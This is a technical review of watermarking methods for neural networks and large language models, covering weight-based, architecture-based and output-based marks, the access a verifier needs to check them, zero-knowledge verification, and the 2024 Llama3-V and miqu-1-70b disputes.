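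The method comes from radio. In third-generation mobile networks, many phones transmit on the same frequency at once, each using its own code, and the base station picks out one phone by matching the signal against that phone's code. Pagnotta and colleagues similarly give each bit of a message its own code. In their formula, $W_{\text{marked}} = W + \gamma C b$, column $c_i$ of $C$ is the code for bit $b_i$, with a random entry of +1 or −1 for each of $R$ weights.

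To read a bit, the owner subtracts the stored unmarked weights from the suspect's weights and multiplies the difference by that bit's code:

$$c_i^\top (W_{\text{marked}} - W) = \gamma R\, b_i + \gamma \sum_{k \neq i} b_k\, c_i^\top c_k$$

The first term is the bit multiplied by $\gamma R$, and the second is interference from the other bits. Because the codes are random, their products mostly cancel, leaving interference of around $\gamma\sqrt{R(P-1)}$ for $P$ bits. The signal is therefore stronger than the interference by a factor of about $\sqrt{R/(P-1)}$, which grows as the owner uses more weights.

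Pagnotta and colleagues expand a 152-bit text message to about 500 bits by adding error correction and 200 known bits for measuring noise. They spread these bits over 200,000 weights, which makes each bit about 20 times stronger than the interference. The same calculation gives a factor of only 1.5 for 256 bits in 576 averaged weights. This low factor helps to explain why direct editing failed for Uchida and colleagues, who also had no stored copy of the original weights to subtract.

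Embedding the text in a network of about 200,000 weights took 11 seconds, and reading it took 2. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy fell from 84.35% to 84.30%. However, the owner must keep a full copy of the unmarked weights.

### A forensic mark that takes a tenth of a second

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) adapts the spread mark to trace stolen language models. Its 128-bit message records when and where a copy of a layer was in use, for instance at a particular data centre, so an owner who finds a stolen copy can work out when and where it was stolen.

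They expand the message to 640 bits with an error-correcting code and padding, then spread it over $R$ randomly chosen weights in one layer. The strength is

$$\gamma = \frac{6\sigma}{\sqrt{R}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. The 6 acts as a safety margin. Brown and colleagues do not subtract the unmarked weights when they read the mark, so those weights act as noise. If the reading is scaled so that each bit contributes +1 or −1, the noise from the original weights has a typical size of $\sigma/(\gamma\sqrt{R})$, or one sixth. An accidental sign change is then very unlikely.

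The changes can still be small. If $R$ is one million, each bit moves each chosen weight by 0.006 standard deviations. The shifts from the 640 bits partly cancel, so together they move a typical weight by about 0.15 standard deviations.

Before adding the mark, Brown and colleagues adjust it to interfere less with later training. They run 2,048 tokens of general text through the model and calculate the gradient $g$, the direction in which the loss on that text rises fastest. They then remove the part of the planned change $\Delta w$ that lies along it:

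$$\Delta w \leftarrow \Delta w - \frac{g^\top \Delta w}{\|g\|^2}\, g$$

For example, if a model has two weights, the gradient is (1, 1) and the planned change is (0.3, −0.1), their overlap (dot product) is 0.2. Dividing by the squared length of the gradient, 2, gives 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 times the gradient from the planned change leaves (0.2, −0.2), which is at right angles to the gradient. To a first approximation, adding this adjusted change does not affect the loss on that text, and a training step along the gradient does not weaken the mark.

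The adjustment removes only one direction out of $R$, so it barely weakens the mark. It also offers limited protection, because real fine-tuning takes many steps in different directions, usually on different text.

The whole calculation takes 0.1 seconds on an A100 graphics processor once the weights and data are loaded. Brown and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens of instructions and answers, at learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits changed, and they report that error correction recovered the full message. A standard decoder for a code of this size can correct only about 7 wrong bits in 511, or 1.4%, so recovery depends on the error rate staying well below 3%.

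The test covers a fairly short run of ordinary fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues say they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark, and they give no figures for the watermark's effect on the model's performance.

### Choosing directions that matter to the model

A spread mark treats all the chosen weights alike. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, look for places where a mark would be hard to remove without damaging the model. They use a middle layer's activations for the last token of a text, which form a list of about 4,000 numbers. A "direction" is a particular combination of those numbers.

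The method calculates two quantities for every direction $u$. The first, $u^\top F u$, measures how much a small change along $u$ alters the model's predictions. The matrix $F$ comes from the gradients of the language-model loss over sample texts. The second, $u^\top C u$, measures how much compression disturbs the activations along $u$. To estimate $C$, the method imitates compression by adding random noise to the activations, setting a tenth of them to zero, or passing the activation vector through a smaller one.

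A good direction has a high value of the first and a low value of the second. The method finds such directions by solving

$$F u = \lambda\, C u \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \lambda = \frac{u^\top F u}{u^\top C u}$$

and ranking the solutions by $\lambda$. It then skips the very best ones, because changing the most sensitive directions would harm the model. In the main setting, it discards any direction with a score above 60% of the highest. Suppose three directions have sensitivities of 9, 4 and 4 and disturbances of 1, 1 and 8. Their scores are 9, 4 and 0.5. The cut-off is 5.4, so the method rejects the first direction and chooses the second.

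The owner keeps between 16 and 64 directions, depending on the model, and assigns each message bit a secret combination of them. Fine-tuning then pushes the activations for a set of challenge texts to the positive or negative side of each combination, while another loss term keeps those activations close to their original values. To read the message, the owner runs the challenge texts through the suspect model and averages the results, so this scheme also requires access to the model's internals and control over its inputs.

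Ding and colleagues tested five language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They recovered every bit of the watermark immediately after embedding it, but the models became worse at predicting text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 5.83 to 6.20 for Llama 3 8B and from 6.35 to 7.24 for Qwen2.5 7B. It rose most for DeepSeek 7B Chat, from 59.52 to 77.31, and that model also lost 7 points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning.

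They then altered the marked models and read the messages again.

| Change to the marked model | Share of bits recovered, across five models |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 100% for all |
| Storing weights with less precision | 87.5% to 100% |
| Setting small weights to zero | 87.5% to 100% |
| Fine-tuning with a small adapter | 87.5% to 100% |
| Distillation that preserves the internal structure | 62.5% to 100% |

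Distillation here means training a copy to imitate the marked model. Ding and colleagues do not guarantee that the watermark survives in a copy that can organise its internal activations differently.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. All are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests an 8-bit message. A random guess gets at least five of eight bits right 36% of the time, so 62.5% is no evidence of a mark. It gets at least seven right about once in 28 tries. Ding and colleagues also use a detection score that measures how far the activations lie on the correct side. This score fell from 3.75 to 0.66 when they fine-tuned DeepSeek, even though all the bits were still correct.

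The cut-off seems to matter. Removing it reduced the share of correct bits on Llama 2 7B after an attack from 87.5% to 12.5%. The evidence for the compression measure is less clear, because removing it left every bit readable but reduced the score from 4.47 to 0.96 after the attack.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, split convolutional filters into frequency components, much as a sound can be split into low and high notes. They store the watermark in components that, by their proof, do not change during fine-tuning if the layer's input contains only low frequencies. The guarantee weakens as real inputs depart from that condition.

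### Message length, time and performance cost

The figures below come from different models and hardware, so only the large differences mean much.

| Scheme | Message length tested | Time to embed | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 256 bits in the main test, up to 2,048 | Part of a normal training run | Test error 8.04% to 7.97% |
| Rouhani and colleagues | 4 to 128 bits | Part of a normal training run | Accuracy between 0.4 points lower and 2.2 points higher |
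| Pagnotta and colleagues | 152 bits and a 1-kilobyte image | 11 seconds for 200,000 weights | Accuracy 84.35% to 84.30% |
| Brown and colleagues | 128 bits | 0.1 seconds for one layer | Not reported |
| Ding and colleagues | Apparently 8 bits in the main tests, up to 64 | 31 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model | Perplexity 3% to 30% higher |

Embedding time hardly matters to an owner who plans the mark before training and needs only one. Ding and colleagues' method added 13 minutes to the 18 that ordinary fine-tuning took on the same model, though it also needed almost twice the graphics memory. Time matters much more if every customer or server needs a different mark. Repeating their embedding step for 1,000 copies would take about 20 days on one processor, while Brown and colleagues' calculation would take less than two minutes.

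Their mark is also the one whose effect on performance is unknown. Pagnotta and colleagues' results suggest that a spread mark can leave performance almost unchanged, but they tested much smaller networks, so an owner would have to measure the effect on a large language model before relying on the mark.

Message lengths differ because the schemes store their bits in different places. A watermark spread across the model can use millions of weights, whereas Ding and colleagues confine theirs to a few dozen directions that the model depends on. In their capacity test, perplexity stayed nearly constant up to 16 bits but rose above 150 at 32 and 64 bits. Sixteen bits are enough to distinguish 65,536 customers but too few for a cryptographic signature.

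## How is a watermark built into a model's architecture?

A network's architecture is how many layers it has, what operation each one performs, how many channels each contains and how the layers connect. Many of these choices are partly arbitrary, since a layer with 60 channels may work about as well as one with 64. An owner can therefore use some of them to encode a secret message. Fine-tuning changes the numbers stored in the layers but not the architecture, so the message stays readable.

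### Hiding a message in the number of channels

Engineers often shrink a network by channel pruning. They rank the channels in a layer by importance, delete the least important ones and retrain the network to recover its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues use the watermark's message to choose the pruning rate, the share of channels to delete in each layer.

A secret key picks the layers that carry the message. The owner splits the message into segments of $l$ bits and gives each of those layers one segment. Pruning rates run from 0 to 0.7, so each of the $2^l$ possible segments gets an interval of width $\Delta = 0.7/2^l$. For a segment with decimal value $d$, the owner aims for the middle of its interval, and the verifier later rounds down to recover $d$:

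$$p = (d + 0.5)\,\Delta, \qquad d = \lfloor p/\Delta \rfloor$$

Suppose the message is 100111 and each layer carries two bits, so $\Delta$ is 0.175.

| Bits | $d$ | Target rate | Channels before | Channels after | Rate the verifier finds | Rate divided by $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.4375 | 64 | 36 | 0.4375 | 2.50, read as 2 |
| 01 | 1 | 0.2625 | 128 | 94 | 0.2656 | 1.52, read as 1 |
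| 11 | 3 | 0.6125 | 256 | 99 | 0.6133 | 3.50, read as 3 |

The verifier needs the channel counts of both the unmarked original and the suspect, because the pruning rate of a layer with 36 channels can't be calculated without knowing that it started with 64. Aiming for the middle of the interval ensures that rounding to a whole number of channels doesn't change the encoded bits, but it also limits how much further pruning the mark can survive. If a thief deletes six more channels from the first layer, the rate becomes 34/64, or 0.53, and the verifier reads 11 instead of 10. With three bits per layer, deleting about three more channels would be enough to change the reading. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that encoding more bits per layer makes the mark weaker against structural changes, but they did not test how well it survives a second round of channel pruning.

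A deeper network can hold a longer watermark. At three bits per layer, the 16 convolutional layers of VGG-19, an older image network, hold 48 bits, and a 164-layer ResNet holds 486.

The owner can mark a trained model but must then retrain it on the original data. Zhao and colleagues used 20 or 40 passes over the data, between an eighth and a fifth of the original training. They also compared ranking channels by the total size of the weights in each filter with ranking them by the scaling factor that batch normalization applies to each channel. The table gives the accuracy when every layer is marked with one to three bits.

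| Dataset and network | Unmarked | Marked, ranked by filter weights | Marked, ranked by scaling factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 92.70% | 91.90% to 92.72% | 91.96% to 92.64% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 94.92% | 93.94% to 94.16% | 93.11% to 93.25% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40 | 93.90% | 93.63% to 93.96% | 91.10% to 92.52% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 70.00% | 68.59% to 69.62% | 68.11% to 68.83% |
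| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 76.80% | 74.03% to 74.77% | 71.95% to 72.63% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | 74.59% | 71.34% to 72.58% | 67.18% to 68.87% |

Zhao and colleagues describe the accuracy loss as very low. That is fair for CIFAR-10 with the better ranking, where the loss stays below one point, but the worst CIFAR-100 result is a drop of 7.4 points. Adi and colleagues' trigger set reduced accuracy by less than half a point on the same dataset, though on a different network. Zhao and colleagues' method also gives the owner a smaller model. The average pruning rate is 35% whatever the length of the message, so longer messages don't reduce accuracy further. An owner who planned to shrink the network anyway would have lost much of this accuracy without a watermark.

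*You are caught stealing my winning lottery ticket!* (2021) starts from a heavily pruned network and can put the owner's signature into the pattern of individual weights that remain. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (2024), a survey, argues that a thief cannot prune such a network further without badly damaging it, because it has no superfluous weights left. A thief could still try letting the deleted weights become nonzero again during fine-tuning, which would obscure the pattern but also lose the efficiency gained from pruning.

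### Fixing operations before an architecture search

Lou and colleagues embed the watermark while designing the network. They use neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a good layout. To save computation, the program designs only a small module, called a cell, and stacks copies of it. A cell is a set of points joined by connections, and each connection carries one operation, which may be a convolution, a pooling step that summarises neighbouring values, or a "skip" that passes the data on unchanged.

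Before the search starts, the owner picks a path through the cell and fixes a randomly chosen operation on each connection along it. The search then fills in the rest of the cell. In one example, the fixed operations are average pooling, a 5 × 5 separable convolution, a 3 × 3 dilated separable convolution and a 3 × 3 separable convolution. (A separable convolution filters each channel separately before mixing the channels, and a dilated one leaves gaps between the points it samples.) The owner fixes four more operations in a second type of cell, which shrinks the image. The finished network stacks 18 cells of the first type and two of the second.

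The operations lie on a path where each one needs the output of the one before, so a thief can rearrange other parts of the computation but has to run these in order.

The restricted search still found accurate networks. Lou and colleagues fixed between one and four operations per cell. The worst average accuracy was 96.16% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.53% without a watermark, and 80.35% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.07%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 73.97% to 72.73% with four fixed operations.

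The search took about five hours on one graphics processor, and the mark adds almost no work for an owner who was going to run the search anyway. But the method cannot mark a model that has already been trained. The 2024 survey lists this as a drawback because owners more often want to protect such models. Lou and colleagues suggest that a designer could also insert the secret operations into a hand-made architecture before training, but they leave testing this to future work.

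### Reading the layout from a processor's cache

Anyone who has the model file can list its operations. Lou and colleagues considered a harder case, in which a thief distributes the stolen model inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor whose memory other programs cannot read. The owner can run the thief's software but cannot inspect it.

Programs on the same processor share a cache, a small and very fast memory that holds recently used code and data. This lets a spy program work out what the model is doing:

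1. The spy removes from the cache a piece of code that both programs share, in this case part of the mathematics library OpenBLAS.
2. It waits for 2,000 processor cycles, which is less than a microsecond.
3. It loads the code again and times the load. A fast load means that the model used the code in the meantime.

Lou and colleagues monitored two OpenBLAS functions that copy blocks of numbers before each matrix multiplication. Different operations call these functions in different timing patterns. In the marked network, whose first cells had 33 channels, a separable convolution produced 33 short bursts and then a single one. Such networks run each separable convolution twice but each dilated convolution only once, which helps distinguish them. A 5 × 5 convolution takes longer than a 3 × 3 one. Pooling uses no matrix multiplication, so it appears as a pause about one and a half times the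 usual length.

A skip also involves no multiplication, and the trace does not show it directly. One of the eight secret operations in the example is a skip, so the trace gives direct evidence for at most seven. The verifier also has to assume some sizes. For example, the trace narrowed one matrix dimension to between 961 and 1,280, and Lou and colleagues chose 1,024 because 32 × 32 is the usual image size.

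They could still pick out the secret operations after adding random noise of up to 30% to the timings, setting 90% of the weights to zero, or inserting useless operations into the cell. They support this with example traces, which show that the method can work, but they give no error rate over many networks, so the results don't establish how often a reading would fail.

The model has to run on an ordinary processor, with the spy program on the same machine. Lou and colleagues also assume that the owner controls that machine well enough to shut down other software, so the method doesn't work on a stolen model that the thief runs on a remote server.

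Most large models run on graphics processors, which leak information in other ways. *Energon* (2025) used power consumption and heat to identify the architecture families of eight language models and eight vision models. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) detected a graphics processor's electromagnetic emissions from a metre away through glass. These results make hardware checks on graphics processors plausible, but they do not show that such checks would work for a watermark, because recognising a family of models is much easier than recovering particular secret operations.

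### Changes the mark survives and changes it does not

Ordinary fine-tuning cannot remove a structural watermark. Zhao and colleagues considered this obvious and did not test it, but Lou and colleagues confirmed it for four kinds of fine-tuning, including retraining all the layers. Setting weights to zero does not remove the watermark either, if the layers keep their shape.

Deleting whole operations is a more serious threat, because Lou and colleagues' check fails if even one secret operation is missing. When they deleted one secret operation from the first type of cell, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 96.53% to between 93.38% and 55.62%, depending on the operation. Deleting all four reduced it to 37.66%. They conclude that this attack is impractical, particularly for a thief who does not know which operations are secret. But they report no retraining after the deletions, and Zhao and colleagues'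 networks recovered most of their accuracy after losing about a third of their channels. A thief with suitable training data might therefore achieve much higher accuracy than these figures suggest.

As both groups concede, training a new network on the marked model's outputs removes the mark entirely, because the copier chooses the new network's architecture. Zhao and colleagues reply that a thief with enough data and computing power to do this would do better to train a model from scratch. This is doubtful, because the marked model supplies answers that the thief would otherwise have to collect or pay for. Lou and colleagues exclude the attack on principle, saying that a model with a completely different architecture is the copier's legitimate property.

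Their position makes sense if the owner wants to protect the design. Architecture search takes a lot of computation, and a thief could take a good design and train it for several tasks. A structural mark does much less to protect what the model has learned. It misses a copy made by training another network on the model's outputs, and it also appears in a network that someone built to the same layout and trained from scratch. A match is evidence that the design was copied, but the owner needs other evidence to prove that the weights were copied too.

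### Unusual structures and standard designs

Even a copied design is hard to prove if other developers could have arrived at it themselves. Lou and colleagues estimate the chance that an unmarked search would produce the same secret operations in one type of cell as

$$\binom{8}{4} \times \left(\frac{1}{8}\right)^4 \approx 1.7\%$$

The first factor counts the ways to choose four of a cell's eight connections, and the second is the chance that all four carry the right operations. For both types of cell together, the estimate is about 0.03%. The formula assumes eight possible operations, but the search used in the experiments offered seven, which would raise the estimate to about 0.085%. The formula also treats all operations as equally likely, although the search strongly favoured some of them on most connections. None of 100 unmarked searches produced a match, which is reassuring, but 100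 searches are too few to confirm a rate this low. An owner can reduce the risk by choosing operations that the search rarely picks.

Channel counts have a similar weakness. An unpruned network has a pruning rate of zero in every layer, so it decodes to a message of all zeros under Zhao and colleagues' formula. Pruning every layer at the same rate repeats the same segment throughout the message. The message therefore has to look random and be long enough that ordinary pruning choices are unlikely to reproduce it.

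A shared architecture does little to prove that one language model was derived from another. In February 2024 the *New York Times* reported that the Chinese company 01.AI had built its model Yi-34B on Meta's Llama 2. The non-profit research group EleutherAI replied that the newspaper had misread a request to rename two of the model's components so that existing software could load it. Yi-34B did use Llama 2's architecture, but 01.AI had prepared its own training data, and most language models have very similar architectures.

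*The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, by Raschka, describes a later and even closer case. Mistral Large 3 has the same architecture as DeepSeek V3, except that it has half as many experts, each twice as large. Mistral AI says it trained the model from scratch, and Raschka thinks this likely because the model has its own system for splitting text into tokens. The case also shows that developers change the number and size of experts for ordinary engineering reasons, so a difference in these numbers need not be a hidden message.

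Language models use only a few basic designs for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* listed 138 models in early December 2026, of which 96 use grouped-query attention or a close relative and 36 use a version of latent attention, with some overlap between categories. An owner could still hide a message in smaller details, such as the width of each layer. But developers have a reason to avoid unusual layouts, because a model that departs from the common standard works with less of the existing software, as EleutherAI points out.

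### Few structural marks for transformers

Almost all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks containing attention and feed-forward layers. Schemes that store a message in the shape of a transformer are hard to find, even among work from 2025 and 2026. According to the 2024 survey, Zhao and colleagues' method applies only to convolutional networks and simple layered ones. The idea might carry over to transformers, since an owner could also prune their layer widths by secret amounts, but the loss of accuracy would need testing.

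Papers on watermarking often use "architecture" to mean something other than the network's layout. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) has a category for watermarks in the model's architecture, but most of the methods in it store the mark in the weights. In *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024), the structural category consists of methods that add new layers. Masrani and colleagues also add layers, called passthrough layers, but their verifier never inspects the layout.

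The most similar recent methods use the experts in mixture-of-experts models. *PathMark* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to send every token of a prompt through a chosen set of experts whenever the prompt contains a secret trigger. In an unmarked model, the router, which assigns tokens to experts, often gives even its preferred experts a probability of only about 0.04, so a small change to the model can alter the choice. PathMark raises the probability for the chosen experts above 0.9 and accepts several experts per layer, so removing one does not break the path. Gao and colleagues report verification accuracy above 99% and a perplexity increase of less than 2%.

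The weights produce this path only while the model processes a triggered prompt. PPMoE, the scheme from Liu and colleagues that gives each customer a different routing pattern, also modifies existing attention weights and leaves every layer the same size. Neither watermark changes the network's architecture. Fine-tuning can change the weights that produce the path, so these schemes lack the main advantage of a structural mark. They also share its main limitation, which is vulnerability to copying through the model's outputs. Gao and colleagues leave such copying out of scope, and Liu and colleagues assume that the thief cannot afford to do it on a large scale.

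## What does the verifier need in order to check a watermark?

To check a watermark, a verifier needs the owner's key and some part of the suspect model to apply it to. The owner already has the key, but how much of the model they can access depends on who runs it and whether that person has any reason to help.

### Published weights, a paid interface and a court

Checking is easiest when the suspect model's weights are on a public site, because the owner can download them and look for any kind of mark without telling anyone. Reading a mark from the weights takes little computing. Uchida and colleagues' 256-bit message needs 256 × 576 = 147,456 multiplications, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. Pagnotta and colleagues' spread mark is also quick to read, provided the owner has kept the unmarked weights. A trigger set takes one run of the model per trigger, and the owner does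 this on a private machine, so nobody else sees the triggers.

Verification is harder if a thief keeps the stolen model on a server and sells access to it. The owner can't read a parameter or architecture watermark through the paid interface, and reading one from hardware traces requires running a program on the same processor as the model. A trigger set still works in principle, because the owner can sign up as a customer, send 100 triggers and pay for them as ordinary requests.

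In a black-box check, the host sees every request and controls every reply, so the check depends on the host's cooperation, even if the host doesn't know a check is happening. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, found that hostile hosts could defeat black-box checks for ten language-model fingerprinting schemes.

A perfect match through an interface is evidence of which model produced the answers, but it doesn't show who holds the weights. The service might be forwarding its customers' requests to the owner's own paid service or to a licensed copy.

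A court can order the host to hand over the weights. Liu and colleagues, who designed the PPMoE watermark, expect owners to rely mainly on white-box checks because obtaining the weights is common practice in copyright disputes. They see a black-box check as a way to decide whether a case is worth pursuing, or as extra support for the case.

A dishonest host could disclose a different model from the one it runs. A neutral expert can guard against this by sending the same ordinary prompts to the live service and the disclosed model and comparing the answers. The comparison is easier to interpret if the expert can turn off random sampling.

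| Watermark | Published weights | Paid interface | Court or neutral expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger set | The owner tests the model in private | The owner can test it, but the host sees the triggers and controls the replies | The expert tests a disclosed copy |
| Parameter watermark | The owner reads it from the file | Out of reach for most schemes | The expert reads it after disclosure |
| Architecture watermark | The owner reads it from the file | Out of reach without hardware traces | The expert reads it after disclosure |

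### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

Two cases of leaked or copied models in 2024 brought this subject to a wider public. Both involved published weights, and no planned watermark publicly settled either case.

On 29 May 2024 three developers, two of them Stanford undergraduates, announced Llama3-V, a model that handles both images and text. They said it could be trained for about $500. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that other users then found that the model's structure and code, apart from some renamed variables, closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, developed by Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. They also found that Llama3-V had the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, including special symbols that the MiniCPM team had newly defined.

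All of this came from public files, and it could be disputed. According to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*, one of the developers, Mustafa Aljadery, replied that Llama3-V was older than MiniCPM's public release and had borrowed only the tokenizer. A user called pzc163, who had posted a long list of similarities, rebutted both points and alerted the MiniCPM team.

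The most telling evidence came from ModelBest on 2 June. Its researchers had spent months scanning and labelling characters from the Tsinghua bamboo slips, which date from China's Warring States period. They had never published the data, yet Llama3-V could read the characters too. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor and ModelBest's chief scientist, also said in Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* that "even the error examples are the same".

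The bamboo slips worked like an unplanned trigger set because the inputs were secret and the source model gave distinctive answers to them. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct readings. Another team could have learned the script from other material and read the same characters correctly, but identical mistakes are hard to explain without copying.

The evidence was incomplete as formal proof. ModelBest had not committed to the data in advance, so outsiders had to take its word that the data was unpublished. TechNode also does not report how many characters the two models were tested on or how many answers matched.

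Nobody had to resolve those gaps, because two of the developers, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, apologised on 3 June and the team withdrew the model (Times Higher Education, *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into 'propaganda'*, 2024). Sharma and Garg said that Aljadery had written the code and that they had not known about the earlier work.

The MiniCPM team also had less to prove than many owners would. Plagiarism Today notes that MiniCPM's Apache 2.0 licence would have allowed the reuse if Llama3-V's developers had given proper credit. Once it was clear that Llama3-V came from MiniCPM, the missing credit was obvious. An owner who accuses someone of stealing a private model must also show how the accused got it, or at least that they had no right to it.

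### The leaked miqu-1-70b

The other case began on or about 28 January 2024, when miqu-1-70b appeared on Hugging Face. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* describes the clues that pointed to Mistral. The model used Mistral's prompt format, its test scores were unusually high, and some people read the name as short for "Mistral quantized". (Quantizing a model means storing its weights with less precision so that it runs on smaller machines.)

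These clues were enough to raise suspicion but little more, because any developer can adopt another company's prompt format. Comparing the weights might have added to the confusion, since Mistral had built the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, and the file could also have resembled other Llama 2 derivatives.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". VentureBeat didn't report what the watermark was, whether anyone checked it, or whether it helped to find the employee. The case shows that at least one company was watermarking the copies it gave to customers, but not that the watermark worked.

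Mensch's statement was enough because nobody disputed it. If the uploader had claimed to have trained the model, Mistral would have needed evidence that an outsider could check. Providing such evidence usually requires revealing something about the watermark key.

### Why showing a trigger set spends it

An opponent who has seen a trigger set can stop the model from responding to it. If the triggers become public, anyone else with a copy of the model can do the same, so a trigger set can be used in only about one public dispute.

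The owner can reveal the trigger set in parts. In Adi and colleagues' scheme, each image and each label has its own commitment, so an owner with 100 triggers could open a different 20 in each of five cases. Twenty answers are weaker evidence than 100, and this only works if the triggers don't share a pattern.

Sending triggers to a paid interface also uses them up, at least partly, because the host can log every request and later look for unusual ones.

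The key to a parameter watermark can also lose its value once it is revealed, because anyone who learns the secret matrix and the marked layer knows exactly which sums of weights to change. A thief could use this knowledge on copies they can still alter, but not on a copy that an expert already holds. The expert should therefore copy the suspect model and publish a hash of the copy before the owner reveals the key. This protects the evidence in the present case, but the key will still be of little use in the next one.

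### Proving a match without showing the key

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. For a watermark like Uchida and colleagues', the owner would prove that they know a key matching the commitment they published on a given date, and that at least 250 of the 256 message bits can be read correctly from the model's weights with that key. The weights, the message and the commitment are public, while the key stays secret.

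The basic step uses one secret row $x$ of the key and the suspect model's averaged weights $w$, all converted to whole numbers. The owner has already committed to $x$ and wants to prove that $\sum_i x_i w_i = s$. This sum and those below are computed modulo a fixed prime $p$, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by $p$.

1. The owner picks a list of random numbers $y$, commits to it, and sends $t = \sum_i y_i w_i$.
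2. The verifier picks a random number $e$ and sends it to the owner.
3. The owner replies with the list $z$, where $z_i = y_i + e\,x_i$.
4. The verifier checks that $z$ fits the commitments to $x$ and $y$, and that

$$\sum_i z_i w_i = t + e\,s$$

Suppose $p$ is 101, the weights are (4, 7) and the secret row is (3, 5). The sum $s$ is 12 + 35 = 47. The owner picks $y$ = (20, 9), which gives 80 + 63 = 143, and sends 42, the remainder after dividing by 101. The verifier sends 6. The owner replies with (20 + 18, 9 + 30) = (38, 39). The verifier calculates 4 × 38 + 7 × 39 = 425 and 42 + 6 × 47 = 324. Both leave a remainder of 21, so the check passes.

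The reply (38, 39) doesn't reveal the row (3, 5), because any other row with the same sum could have produced the same reply with a different choice of $y$. An owner who falsely claimed a sum of 48 would pass the check for only one of the 101 possible values of $e$. With a prime of nearly 80 digits, the chance of passing with a false claim is negligible.

Step 4 needs a commitment that lets the verifier combine committed numbers without opening them. An ordinary hash doesn't allow that, so an owner who used one would have to prove the hash calculation too. A complete proof would also hide $s$ and show only that it has the right sign, since the bit depends only on the sign.

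For Uchida and colleagues' key, the replies alone would contain 147,456 numbers, or about 4.7 megabytes at 32 bytes each, not counting the proofs about signs. More elaborate proof systems can make the result much smaller, but the owner usually has to do more computation. The owner can also calculate $e$ by hashing the first message instead of waiting for a verifier to choose it, which makes the whole exchange a file that anyone can check later.

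Handling a trigger set in this way takes far more computation. The owner has to prove that the suspect model gives certain answers to hidden inputs, so the proof has to cover everything the network does to those inputs. By my count of its layers, the usual ResNet-18 for CIFAR-sized images performs about 555 million multiplications per image. 100 triggers therefore require about 55 billion, nearly 400,000 times as many as the parameter mark. The non-linear steps between the layers add further computation.

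A zero-knowledge proof hides the key but not the model, and the owner needs the suspect's weights to construct it. If the model is behind a paid interface, the proof can't keep the triggers from the host, which has to receive them to answer them. A valid proof also doesn't rule out a forged key, which is why the date on the commitment matters. In a court case, it may be simpler to show the key to one expert under a confidentiality order. Zero-knowledge proofs are more attractive when the weights are public and the owner wants to convince everyone without trusting anyone with the key.

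### SEAL: one mark with two ways to read it

An owner who watermarks a model before release may not know whether a suspect model will later appear as a downloadable file or a paid service. *SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a watermark for language models that the owner can check in either case.

One watermarking method uses facts that the model already knows, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and each fact carries one bit. The owner edits the weights so that the activations for the subject, "Paris", line up with one of two secret directions at a chosen layer, one for 0 and the other for 1. The edit keeps the answer, "France", unchanged. EditMark changes weights in a similar way, but its message is in the model's answers.

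A verifier with the weights runs the facts through the model and measures the cosine similarity between each subject's activations and each direction. Real activations have thousands of entries, but an example with two shows the calculation. If the direction for 0 were (1, 0), the direction for 1 were (0, 1), and the activations were (3, 1), the similarities would be 0.95 and 0.32, so the verifier would read a 0.

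Without the weights, the verifier checks the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. The shifted activations change these scores slightly as they pass through the later layers, but not enough to alter the answer. The verifier records the marked model's scores for a few chosen tokens in advance, then compares them with the suspect model's. Later training also shifts the scores, so the method uses pairs of queries to estimate that general drift and correct for it.

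Dai and colleagues tested six language models and messages of up to 1,024 bits. After fine-tuning, distillation, quantization and merging with other models, an average of 0.95% of the bits were wrong when the verifier had access to the weights and 1.21% when it did not. At 1.21%, a 1,024-bit message would have about 12 wrong bits, few enough for an error-correcting code to repair.

The two figures are surprisingly close, but checking "without the weights" requires more access here than it does for a trigger set. The verifier needs the numerical scores of particular tokens. Dai and colleagues consider this realistic because most commercial services offer such scores. However, the host of a stolen model does not have to provide them, and if the service returns only text, the verifier has nothing to compare. SEAL works well for published weights and interfaces that provide token scores, but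 it would be less useful against a thief who sells a simple chat service.

### Marks in the weights that show up in ordinary text

Other schemes need only text generated by the model. The owner changes the weights so that all of this text carries a faint statistical trace, which the owner can test for. These schemes are mainly meant to trace text, but an owner who has found a suspicious service can also use them to check it, by asking it ordinary questions and scoring the replies. This requires no secret prompt, so the host has no unusual request to notice.

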